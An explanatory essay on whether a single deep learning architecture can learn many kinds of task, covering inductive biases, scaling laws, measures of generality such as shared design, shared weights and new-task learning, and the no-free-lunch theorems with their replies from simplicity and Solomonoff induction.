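# Whether one deep learning architecture can learn many different kinds of task, and how long finding it might take

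## What an architecture is and how the question arose

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic that learn from examples rather than follow hand-written rules. Most current systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text use it. For years, each of these tasks had its own network design, or architecture. A general architecture would be a single design that could learn them all. Researchers disagree about whether the transformer, the 2017 design behind most large AI models, is already one, and about how long it would take to find a better one.

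### Networks, training and what surrounds them

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into another, such as one score for "cat" and one for "dog". It does this through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as one that replaces every negative sum with zero. The weights start out random, so an untrained network gives useless scores.

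Training changes the weights. A program runs an example through the network and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the output was. A common choice is the squared error, (ȳ − y)², where ȳ is the network's output and y the right answer. The program then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, many thousands of times. A low loss on the training examples is not enough, because a network can fit those and still fail on new ones. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, reported suggestive evidence that such overfitting explains why popular image classifiers get 20 per cent or more of test pictures wrong.

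A network's architecture is the fixed plan of which operations it performs, in what order, and how they connect. People often credit an architecture with results that owe as much to other factors. The Vision Transformer, an image classifier built at Google, is a useful example for separating an architecture's contribution from those of other factors. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes its architecture, which cuts a picture into square patches and passes them through a stack of layers. The "Base" version has 12 layers and 86 million weights.

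The training objective is the task on which gradient descent reduces the network's loss. When the team first trained the Base network to fill in hidden patches, it reached 79.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo benchmark, about 4 points less than when the first round of training used labelled pictures. The team also varied the amount of data, from 1.3 million pictures to 303 million. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights. The team used a learning rate of 0.003 on the small collection and 0.0008 for the Base network on the large one. The program around the model crops and resizes the pictures here, and in a chatbot it may fetch documents or run tools. The number of layers is a borderline case, because many papers list it among the hyperparameters although it is part of the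 network's design.

Confusing an architecture with its training procedure leads to wrong conclusions. The Vision Transformer beat the ResNet, the standard image network of the time, when both were trained on very large image collections. Yet *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) recounts that later researchers brought ResNets to similar accuracy with modern training procedures. At least part of the Vision Transformer's apparent advantage therefore came from training rather than architecture.

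### What convolution, recurrence and attention build in

Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, so examples alone can't determine what a network should do with a new case. The network also needs an inductive bias, which Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, define as whatever lets a learning algorithm prioritize one solution over another independently of the data. Much of this bias comes from the architecture, though some can come from the objective or the hyperparameters. A good bias reduces the number of examples needed for training, but a mismatched one rules out the right answer or makes it hard to reach.

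The simplest layer is the fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each pair of input and output. Its inductive bias is very weak because any pixel in an image can affect any output, and the layer's structure doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours.

Convolution slides a small window of weights, perhaps three pixels by three, across an image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related (locality) and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears (translation invariance).

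A recurrent layer suits sequences because it reads one item at a time and updates a running summary, using the same weights at each step. This design builds in order and a bias toward recent items, since information from an early item can influence a later one only if it survives every update in between.

In attention, each token (a piece of a word, say, or a patch of an image) draws information directly from all the others, in proportions that depend on learned relevance. The distance between tokens has no effect unless designers build it in. Plain attention does not account for order either, so designers usually add a position marker to every token. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) formalizes this by classifying attention layers as graph neural networks, which compute over items and the links among them. Plain attention links every item to every other, and masking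 some pairs gives a sparser graph with a stronger bias.

### The cat that moves across the picture

Suppose a network must recognise a cat that sits on the left in one photograph and on the right in the next. In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) reduced this task to a problem simple enough to prove results about. Their artificial image consists of k patches of d numbers each. One patch, picked at random, holds either a signal (the cat) or its negative, plus noise, and the others hold only noise. The network must tell which of the two is present, wherever it lies.

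They compared three small networks. In the fully connected one, every unit has a weight for every number in the image. In the locally connected one, each unit covers a single patch and has its own weights, so the network must learn to recognize the cat separately in each place. The convolutional network uses the same d weights for every patch.

| Design | Weights | Training examples needed | With k = 100 and d = 100 |
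|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | k²d | at least about k²d | 1,000,000 or more |
| Locally connected | kd | between about kd and k(k + d) | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Convolutional | d | at most about k + d | 200 or fewer |

The formulas leave out constant factors, logarithms and the noise level, so the last column gives only rough proportions. The fully connected network needs k times as much data to find out where the patches are, and k times as much again because it has to learn the cat separately in each one.

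The fully connected network in the proof can represent the convolutional solution if most of its weights are zero and the rest are copies of one another. A sufficiently clever training procedure could exploit this and eliminate the gap. The result of Lahoti and colleagues holds for procedures like ordinary gradient descent, which do not favor that arrangement. So the bias changes what training finds from a given number of examples, but it does not change what the fully connected network could compute.

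Convolution applies the same operation everywhere, so it has no ready way to treat one place differently from another, which is a drawback when position matters. In *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) gave networks a simple task: take a pair of coordinates and mark the matching pixel on a 64-by-64 canvas. They trained the networks on a random 80 per cent of the positions and tested them on the rest. The best convolutional network reached about 86 per cent, after more than an hour of training and with some 200,000 weights. When the researchers instead held back one quarter of the canvas, the networks learned almost nothing that carried over to it.

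The repair was to feed each convolution two extra channels holding the horizontal and vertical coordinates. With this change, a network with 7,500 weights reached 100 per cent accuracy on both tests after 10 to 20 seconds of training. Training can also push the weights on those channels to zero, which leaves an ordinary convolution, so the layer can learn from the data whether position matters.

Real convolutional networks do not fully achieve the expected saving either. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved or resized pictures by one pixel, a change no person would notice, and under some of their procedures the network's top answer changed in nearly 30 per cent of cases. With ordinary crops the figure was much lower, around 6 per cent for several of the networks. The cause is subsampling. Most designs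 reduce computation by keeping only every second position at several stages, so a detector that responds strongly at even pixels may not respond at odd ones. In one of the networks, the positions kept at the end are 60 pixels apart in each direction, so we can expect exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600.

### When data can stand in for a bias

If a built-in bias reduces the number of examples a network needs, a network with less bias should do as well if it has more examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested this on a large scale with the Vision Transformer. It keeps some sharing, since every patch passes through the same weights, but its attention layers have no locality, and its position markers start with no information about which patches adjoin. Trained on the 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, it scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size. The researchers then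 trained both kinds of network on subsets of the larger collection, with the hyperparameters held fixed. With 9 million pictures, the ResNet was far ahead of a Vision Transformer that used a similar amount of computation. With 90 million or more, the Vision Transformer was ahead. It had also learned the layout of a picture from the training data, since neighbouring patches now had similar position markers and the markers showed a pattern of rows and columns.

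*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) measured how faithfully a network's internal signals move when the picture moves. In the early and middle layers, they move less faithfully in vision transformers, which learn this behavior, than in convolutional networks, which have it built in.

More recent work has found the same trade-off. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) describes a way of adding spatial bias to vision transformers. It brought only marginal gains in the larger models trained on all of ImageNet, but substantial ones where data were scarce, even in models with hundreds of millions of weights. Plain attention has also done badly in some fields. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) includes a test on predicting the forces among atoms, where rotating a molecule must rotate the forces with it. A transformer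 built without that symmetry or any representation of which atoms are neighbours stopped improving early in training. This was one side experiment, presented as a case of training instability, so a better training recipe might have fixed the problem. Still, it suggests that results from photographs, which are easy to collect by the million, may not hold in other fields.

### Compute and scaling laws

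Data is one price of a weak bias and computation is the other. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication or an addition, and the total number of them in a training run measures its compute. Researchers train a series of networks of different sizes, record the loss of each, and fit a curve. Such a curve is a scaling law, and its simple form is

L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−g)

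Here C is the training compute in FLOPs and L(C) is the loss that the formula predicts. L0 is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The constant a sets how far above the floor the curve lies, and the exponent g sets how fast that gap shrinks as compute grows. Halving the gap takes 2^(1/g) times as much compute. For example, if g were 0.1, it would take 1,024 times as much.

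The formula can also be used to estimate how much compute a better architecture would save. If two designs share L0 and g but one has an a that is 10 per cent lower, it reaches any given loss with about 2.9 times less compute, because (1/0.9)^10 is about 2.9. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found a similar saving for the Vision Transformer, which needed two to four times less compute than ResNets for equal accuracy on the large collection. A difference in g matters more in the long run, because the advantage grows with scale. It also means that small trials can mislead, since the curves can cross. In the same experiments, networks that combined convolution with attention slightly outperformed the Vision Transformer at small compute budgets, but the difference vanished in larger models.

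A scaling law is only a fit to results from one architecture, objective, kind of data and training recipe, over the range measured.

### One design for each problem

From about 2012 to 2017, as deep learning spread, strong biases were the sensible choice, and each field had its own. Vision used convolution, translation relied mainly on recurrence, and speech recognition had its own designs for sound. Even within vision, the standard parts often fell short. Liu and colleagues list networks for detecting objects and for generating images whose designers sensed a weakness in plain convolution and added special layers to get around it. Designers had to redo much of this work for each new problem.

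*One Model To Learn Them All*, a Google paper dated 16 June 2017, began with the complaint that deep learning gave great results in many fields, but every problem required research into the architecture and "a long period of tuning". The paper asked whether a single deep learning model could serve several domains, and presented a first attempt, MultiModel, which learned eight tasks at once. Five days later, two of MultiModel's creators, Kaiser and Gomez (2017), wrote in a post titled *MultiModel* that existing architectures were "highly specialized to specific domains of application". They asked whether a convergence of the domains would lead to "a unified model capable of performing well across multiple domains". They named one of the idea's forerunners, Google's system for translating among many languages with a single network, but that system handled only text, while the new question covered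 sight, sound and language.

Kaiser and Gomez expected models trained across domains to be the next step in deep learning, but they gave no date. Their question has since split into whether anyone can find an architecture that learns many different kinds of task without a redesign for each, and how long finding it might take.

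## What "a single general architecture" can mean

The claim that one architecture can learn many kinds of task can mean that engineers can reuse the same design for different tasks, that a single trained network can perform many tasks, or that a network can keep learning new tasks after its training ends. Some of these are much harder to achieve than others, and evidence for one may not support another.

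### Shared design, shared weights and new-task learning

An architecture is a shared design for a list of tasks if engineers can train a separate network from scratch on each task, without changing the architecture, and every network reaches the score that counts as doing its task well. Each task t has its own weights, w_t.

Shared weights means that one set of weights, w, reaches the score on every task on the list. The same trained network captions photographs, answers questions and moves a robot arm without being retrained between tasks.

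New-task learning is a trained network's ability to reach the score, with a little help, on a task that is not on the list. The help may be an instruction or some examples in the prompt, a short round of further training, or some practice by the network.

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) distinguished between sharing a design across tasks and sharing weights. Their DeepMind network, Gato, plays Atari games, captions images and stacks blocks with one set of weights. They noted that research on learning to act more commonly used the same architecture and hyperparameters across tasks but trained different weights for each.

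An architecture that works when trained separately on each kind of task may do worse when one network has to learn them all. A network with Gato's architecture and size, trained only on Atari, beat the average human at 44 games, while Gato itself did so at 23. Learning many tasks also doesn't necessarily make new ones easier to learn. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data to test whether a smaller version of Gato would learn them faster than a network that started from random weights. The earlier training helped on three. On the fourth, the Atari game of boxing, it didn't help, and the random start seemed to work better. The team suspected that the game's screen looked too different from everything else in the data.

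The ability to learn new tasks can also be limited to one kind of data. A language model may learn a new text task from three examples in its prompt but be unable to take in a sound recording.

### Five tests of a claim to generality

An obvious measure of generality is the breadth of tasks an architecture can learn, which depends more on their variety than their number. For example, 254 of the 604 tasks that Gato learned came from a single family of 3D navigation environments. In *On Path to Multimodal Generalist*, Fei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested over 100 models on a benchmark of more than 700 tasks, which cover five main modalities and include both understanding and generating content.

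Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that even a very wide benchmark measures the wrong thing if developers know the tasks in advance, because they can prepare for each one. He distinguished system-centric generalisation, in which a program copes with cases it has not met before, from developer-aware generalisation, in which its developers have not met them either and so could not have built the answers into the design. To pass on breadth, an architecture should therefore have to handle several modalities, several kinds of output, and some tasks that outsiders chose after the design was final. Even without surprise tasks, a broad test can reveal weaknesses. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) covered perception, reasoning and control, and found that GPT-5, which it rated the strongest general-purpose model, struggled with cooperative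 games and questions about 3D space.

A system can also do many things badly, so the gap to the best specialist needs its own test. *Omni-SMoLA* (2023) cites research in which a single model for many image-and-text tasks did noticeably worse than models trained for one task. Is such a gap unavoidable? *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a theorem that bears on this. It concerns networks that predict the next token, and it defines a network's excess on task t as

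Δ_t = L*_t − H_t

Here H_t is the loss that no predictor could avoid, because the next token is partly random. L*_t is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach using only what the network's internal representation keeps of its input. The excess is zero if the representation keeps everything the task needs. According to the theorem, a generalist with zero excess on all the tasks' combined data also has zero excess on each task, and so matches every specialist. A specialist that treats two situations as the same has a positive excess on any other task that depends on telling them apart.

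So generality need not reduce performance in principle. But the result assumes a network that has lost nothing, and real networks have limited size and training, so the gap between general and specialist systems still has to be measured. A sensible pass mark would be a score within a few per cent of the specialist's on every task, because an average can hide a total failure. A system that equals the specialist on nineteen tasks and scores zero on the twentieth still averages 95 per cent of the specialist's score.

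Transfer is the improvement that training on one task brings to another, and interference is the corresponding harm. In a talk with the same title as the benchmark paper, Fei (2025) gave a strict rule for transfer, which requires a model trained on tasks A and B together to beat both the same model trained on A alone and the same model trained on B alone. That rule is a good standard, but applying it to a hundred models would mean retraining each one many times. As a proxy, the benchmark counts any win over the best specialist as evidence of transfer.

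The stand-in can err in both directions. A generalist may win because it is bigger or saw more data, without any help from the other tasks. It may also lose even though the other tasks helped it, because the specialist has trained on the benchmark's training set and the generalist has not. Fei acknowledged that this makes the comparison unfair. Few of the generalists surpassed the specialists, and none reached the top level of the scheme, which requires that training on other modalities lift a model above the best language specialists on language tasks.

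Human design work covers everything a person decides when adding a task, including the layers, how the data is split into tokens, the loss, and the learning rate. Kriuk's independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) also counts choosing a prompt template or what a language model should retrieve, since a person still makes those choices for each task. An architecture passes if someone can add a task by supplying data and a measure of success, while leaving every other setting as it was for the earlier tasks.

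The remaining test is how much data each added task needs. Chollet argued that unlimited training data lets developers reach any level of skill, so a high score proves little about the learner unless we know how much data it used. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. A trained network would pass if it reached the specialist's score with far less data than the same architecture needs from random weights, and did so on most new tasks. Gato gives an idea of how large an effect to look for. All its robot data showed red blocks being stacked on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took people 2 hours and 45 minutes to record, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time. A baseline trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

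### Hard cases

Suppose an engineer combines a hundred specialist models, each with its own design, and adds a switch that sends each input to the right one. To a user, this is one program that does a hundred tasks. It performs as well as the specialists because it consists of them. If breadth and the gap to specialists were the only tests, it would pass as a general system.

It fails the others. Training the translator cannot improve the image classifier, so there is no transfer. An engineer has to design a new network for task 101, and training it takes as much data as if the other hundred networks didn't exist. This would not count as discovering a general architecture. If all hundred specialists had the same architecture, they would share a design, but each would still have its own weights.

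The number of weights is another clue. *OFASys* (2022), which describes a system for building models that learn many tasks, compares fifteen specialists of 186 million weights each with a single generalist of 270 million. Together, the specialists have about 2.8 billion weights, roughly ten times as many as the generalist.

Some real networks contain something like a switch. In a mixture of experts, a layer holds many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) treats the success of such models as evidence that generality does not work, since they do best through internal specialisation. That conclusion seems too quick, because a general architecture has to avoid needing a person to divide up the work for each new task. If training itself decides which sub-network handles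 what, and the other layers still serve every task, then the model can show transfer and can take on a new task without a new design. Each model has to be tested to find out whether it does.

A transformer with a hand-built encoder for each modality falls in between. *Generalist Multimodal AI* (Munikoti, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the usual arrangement. Separate encoders, typically trained independently, turn pictures or sound into numbers, and another component converts these into a form that a language model can use. Adding a task may take no design work if the system already handles its modality, but adding a modality takes a lot, because somebody has to design or choose an encoder and fit it to the rest of the system. Such a system can share weights across a wide range of tasks, but only in modalities for which people have prepared encoders.

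When a language model calls a chess program, the combined system plays superb chess, but the network has learned only when to call the program. Someone had to build that program specifically for chess. The simplest way to find out where a skill resides is to remove a component and see whether the skill remains, and this system loses its skill at chess when the chess program is removed.

General-purpose tools are harder to classify. Soni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, gave a model a few of them, including tools for writing and running code, searching the web and opening files. Their agent beat the best previously published results on three varied benchmarks, by 9.1, 1.3 and 9.1 percentage points. Nobody added a tool for each task, so the system needed little human design work per task. But the result is poor evidence about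 the architecture of the network inside the system, since a different network with the same tools might do as well.

A game-playing algorithm that starts from random weights for each game, as AlphaZero and DreamerV3 do, shares its design across games but not its weights. Nothing it learns in one game carries over to the next. Any adjustment to the settings between games would weaken the claim that the design is shared.

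The last case is a very wide plain network. In principle, it can represent almost any function, but that is not enough to make it a general architecture. Training may still fail to find a solution, as the fully connected network in the moving-cat problem showed. The plain network is a shared design only for the tasks it learns from a realistic amount of data and computing.

### Is "general" only a matter of degree?

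One could object that these distinctions don't matter, because no system is general in an absolute sense. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025) reports a public dispute over this. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said that even human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to us. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

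Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied that the constraints matter, because a system with finite memory and time can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems, and effort spent on one task is not available for another. They expect an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse on proteins than a protein specialist. This is mainly an argument against sharing weights across tasks. It leaves open whether engineers could train one architecture separately on each task. However, the paper also rejects the idea of a single architecture for everything, and it attributes the success of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, partly to design choices made for that task.

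Hassabis's defence doesn't help much either, since the wide plain network already comes close to meeting his standard. The objectors are right that generality comes in degrees. That is no reason to drop the word, provided someone can measure the degree, and the human work needed per new task is measurable. Kriuk proposes an index:

α = (1 − h/h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that people must choose by hand for each task, h_max is the number for a fully hand-tuned specialist, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings, and the system needs 5 and performs 95 per cent as well, α is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The switch scores zero because people had to choose all the settings by hand for each of its hundred specialists.

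The index is crude, as its author admits. Developers can game it by turning a setting into a constant chosen beforehand. It also treats all settings as equally important, although some matter more than others. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) measured how strongly each setting was associated with performance. Across 54 Atari games, the learning rate had the strongest association for every algorithm. The results varied far more across 57 environments that require continuous movement, such as simulated robot tasks. For one algorithm, the learning rate mattered most overall, but in five of these environments the dominant setting was the action horizon, which is not one of the settings people usually tune.

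A more direct method is to ban tuning for individual tasks and measure how much performance drops. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this by requiring one setting for all environments. No single learning rate let DQN, a well-known algorithm for learning games, solve even a majority of the environments, and a value that suited one could be among the worst for another. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, applied a related method to several variants of a popular algorithm, PPO. They concluded that some reported improvements may come from heavier reliance on tuning. A new architecture could likewise look more general than its predecessor because its inventors spent longer adjusting it to each task.

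These methods don't measure all human work. For example, nobody has a good count of the hours spent cleaning data or deciding what a good score is. But the methods are enough to compare two architectures on the same tasks, so experiments can answer the question of degree.

| Sense | What stays the same across tasks | What would show it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Shared design | The architecture and its settings; the weights differ | Fresh networks come within a few per cent of the best specialist on every task, across several modalities, including tasks that outsiders chose after the design was final, and nobody changes the plan or retunes the settings |
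| Shared weights | The architecture and one set of weights | A single network comes equally close on every task, and training on the tasks together beats training the same network on each alone |
| New-task learning | The trained network, apart from a prompt, a little further training or some practice | On most tasks absent from its training, the network reaches the specialist's score with far less data than the same architecture needs from random weights, and with no new design work |

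## Whether a learner for every kind of task can exist

A general architecture has to learn tasks its designers did not have in mind. The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule this out. David Wolpert published the best-known version in 1996, and people have often cited it as a reason to design a separate learner for each problem.

### Wolpert's theorem and its assumptions

A rule gives each input in a fixed set one of two labels. A learner sees the labels that the true rule gives to some of the inputs and guesses the rest. Wolpert proved that if we average over all possible rules, giving each the same weight, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen labels right.

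A "learner" here is any procedure that turns training data into guesses, including one that always gives the same answer and one that predicts that every pattern will break. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three mornings, there are eight possible histories and 128 methods of prediction. Every method gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one. The methods therefore have the same spread of results, and so the same average.

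The theorem requires every rule to be equally likely. The learner must also be scored only on inputs absent from the training data, whereas in most learning theory all inputs count, so a learner gets credit for remembering what it saw. Each guess must be scored as either right or wrong, since the result may fail for other measures of error. The assumption of equal likelihood matters most, because it is the only one that real tasks could violate.

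### Four inputs and sixteen rules

Suppose there are only four possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules for labelling them, which we can write as strings such as 0000 or 0110. The learner sees the first three labels and guesses the fourth. If it sees 0, 0, 0, two rules remain, 0000 and 0001. They are equally likely, so either guess is right half the time. The other seven combinations of three labels also each leave two rules that differ only in the last label, so whatever the learner guesses, it is right under 8 of the 16 rules.

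Now make the simple rules more common. Give the two constant rules, 0000 and 1111, a probability of 1/4 each, the two alternating rules, 0101 and 1010, 1/16 each, and the other twelve 1/32 each. These add up to 1. After seeing 0, 0, 0, a learner that guesses 0 is right with probability

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/32) = 8/9

| Labels seen | Probabilities of the two rules left | Chance that the better guess is right |
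|---|---|---|
| 000 or 111 | 1/4 and 1/32 | 8/9 |
| 010 or 101 | 1/16 and 1/32 | 2/3 |
| 001, 011, 100 or 110 | 1/32 and 1/32 | 1/2 |

Over all the cases, a learner that always picks the more likely rule is right three quarters of the time, compared with a quarter for one that always picks the less likely rule. But this advantage depends on the learner preferring the rules that are actually more likely. If 0001 had probability 1/4 and 0000 had probability 1/32, a learner that guesses 0 after three zeros would be right only one time in nine.

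Wolpert does not claim that all problems are equally likely. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he argues that a learner's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets, and that showing that the real distribution is uneven is not enough to favour any learner. In the small example, if 0000 and 0001 both became more common by the same amount, the distribution would be uneven, but a learner that had seen three zeros would still have to guess the fourth digit.

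The same problem arises when developers choose among learners by testing them. They often use cross-validation, which means holding back some of the data and keeping whichever learner does best on it. Wolpert considers a scientist who instead keeps the learner that does worst. Over all possible problems, this scientist's choice beats the usual one as often as the reverse. Yet nobody would choose learners this way, which Wolpert takes to show that scientists all share an assumption about the world that they have never managed to write down.

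Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the common summary that all learners are equivalent. They argue that treating every rule as equally likely assumes from the start that learning is impossible. The weaker claim that no procedure working from data alone can succeed on every possible problem still holds, so every procedure must have an inductive bias. This is compatible with a general architecture if the tasks people care about have enough in common for one bias to suit them all.

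### Are real tasks simple?

One candidate for what they have in common is simplicity. The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string of data:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Here x is the string, U is a fixed computer, and p is any program that makes U output x. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) explains that a string of a million 1s has a very short description, while the results of a million coin tosses would probably take about a million bits to describe. Nearly all strings resemble the coin tosses, and at most one in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself.

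An average over all rules is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used this to answer Wolpert's theorem in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They argued that real data are highly compressible and neural networks favour simple rules, so a single kind of network can do well on many kinds of problem.

The evidence for the claim about data comes from using trained networks to compress labels. You can send a dataset's labels by sending a network that predicts them, plus the information needed to correct its mistakes. This would save nothing if the labels were random. On most of the tables of data tested, and on two standard collections of small photographs, the network and corrections together were much shorter than the plain list of labels.

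They then gave an image network data that had nothing to do with images. They took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each column into one pixel, and trained a small convolutional network on the result. Neighbouring pixels had no special relation, so the locality built into convolution was of no use. The network still predicted well on new rows. To explain why, the team used a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ:

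test error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

K is the length in bits of the compressed network, and n is the number of training examples. For instance, if a network compresses to 1,000 bits and is trained on 100,000 examples, its test error will exceed its training error by at most about 6 percentage points, with 99 per cent confidence. In the experiment, the bound came close to the measured test error. The bound depends on the network's compressed size but not on what the data are about, so Goldblum and colleagues credited nearly all of the success to a preference for simple rules.

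They also tested language models on number sequences generated by short formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, produces 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its formula, and the largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences most strongly. This is weak evidence about architecture, since GPT-3 could have learned the preference from its training text. A test of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights provides stronger evidence. These untrained networks generated repetitive ten-symbol strings far more often than chance would explain, and training strengthened the tendency.

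The untrained networks are the best evidence that some bias towards simplicity comes from the design itself. But repetition is a very easy kind of simplicity, and a tendency to repeat is far from the ability to learn chemistry. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that a transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it can't carry out many procedures that are short to write down but take a long time to run.

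Another experiment addressed the habit of choosing small networks for small datasets and large ones for large datasets. Goldblum and colleagues mixed the outputs of GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, with those of a Vision Transformer. The model learned the transformer's share, c, during training, and a penalty of λc² kept c small unless a larger value improved the fit enough to offset it. The mixture did well on both small and large datasets, while each network alone did well on only one of the two sizes. However, this is a small version of the switch among specialists, because people designed both networks and decided which counted as simple.

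The team also calculated, with more than 99 per cent confidence, that if a developer used 20,000 held-back examples to choose among 100 million models, the chosen model's true error would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. The calculation does not guarantee that any of the models is good.

A bias toward simplicity can also do harm. In shortcut learning, a network relies on an easy clue, such as the grass behind a cow, and misses the feature that matters. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks on which the bias of standard networks is not the best one. In that paper, learning a new nonlinear function for the network's units from each dataset improved results on particular datasets. If that holds widely, a bias that works tolerably on most tasks may still perform worse on a given task than one fitted to it.

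### Simple in which language?

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) objects that the newer accounts appeal to simplicity where they need a theorem. Classical learning theory has a proof that if a learner chooses from a limited class of rules, its error on new data will probably be close to its error on the training data. The newer accounts concern the simplicity of the single rule that the network ends up with, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this simplicity to success on new data in the same way. The type of bound that Goldblum and colleagues used does not provide the same guarantee, because it is tight only if rules that fit the data turn out to be compressible, which depends on the data.

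Sterkenburg and colleagues consider two explanations for why patterns in data would be simple. One is that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as a claim about everything. The other is that the simple patterns may come partly from the choices of scientists and engineers, who decide what to measure, how to sort it and what to put in a dataset. In that case, success on prepared datasets could overstate how well the same learner would do on data that nobody has organized.

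There is also the matter of what counts as simple. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, put to Goldblum's team the question "low complexity relative to what, and why?" They illustrate it with a rule that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another. Suppose we see that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. What does it do with 0? Most people would say 0, on the theory that the rule is f(x) = x. But the rule

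f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19,

fits all three observations and gives 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit them, and each possible answer for 0 has equally many rules on its side. The first rule is shorter in ordinary notation. In a programming language that had the second as a built-in command, the order could be reversed. For long strings this matters less, since switching languages changes the complexity by no more than the length of a translation program, but that length can be large compared with the data for one task.

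Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience alone cannot settle which language is right. Learning from past problems how to approach the next one is itself a learning problem, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it too. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed rule for answering numbers. Each day one number comes up, and every creature whose rule gives the wrong answer dies. If the original population contained every possible rule in equal numbers, the creatures that survive the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection produces good guessers only if the starting population was already uneven in a helpful way.

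### The ideal learner and its price

The answer of Ebtekar and colleagues builds on Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction from the 1960s. It considers every possible computer program, keeps those whose output begins with the data seen so far, and lets them vote on what comes next. A program's vote halves with each extra bit of length:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

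The weights in the four-input example follow this pattern if the shortest descriptions of the constant, alternating and remaining rules are 2, 4 and 5 bits long and nothing else contributes to the weights. Solomonoff induction can do worse than a given program, but its total loss exceeds the program's by at most roughly the program's length in bits, no matter how much data there is.

Ebtekar and colleagues deal with the choice of language by letting the programs use everything the learner already has access to, including its software and stored data. They prove that a rival can then do much better only if its code contains information about the data that the learner did not have, like a student who has seen the exam answers. Wolpert complained that earlier replies of this sort simply assume a prior distribution and then show that some learners do better under it. Ebtekar and colleagues accept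 that no learner can avoid a starting bias and claim only that no realistic alternative would be substantially better than theirs.

Nobody can build this learner, because there is no general way to find out whether a program will ever produce the next piece of output. No computer can therefore work out the votes, or even approximate them well. For any learner that a computer can run, another learner that is no slower does vastly better on some sequence. In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter proved that some learner beats chance under this kind of weighting, but they called the result "extremely weak", and it holds only on average over problems.

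Even a learner that always picks the simplest rule that fits its training data can go wrong. For example, the inputs might be the sixteen four-digit binary numbers, each labeled with its first digit. If the training data contain only the eight numbers that begin with 0, the simplest fit is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. Training data drawn at random would very likely include numbers that begin with 1, which would rule out "always 0".

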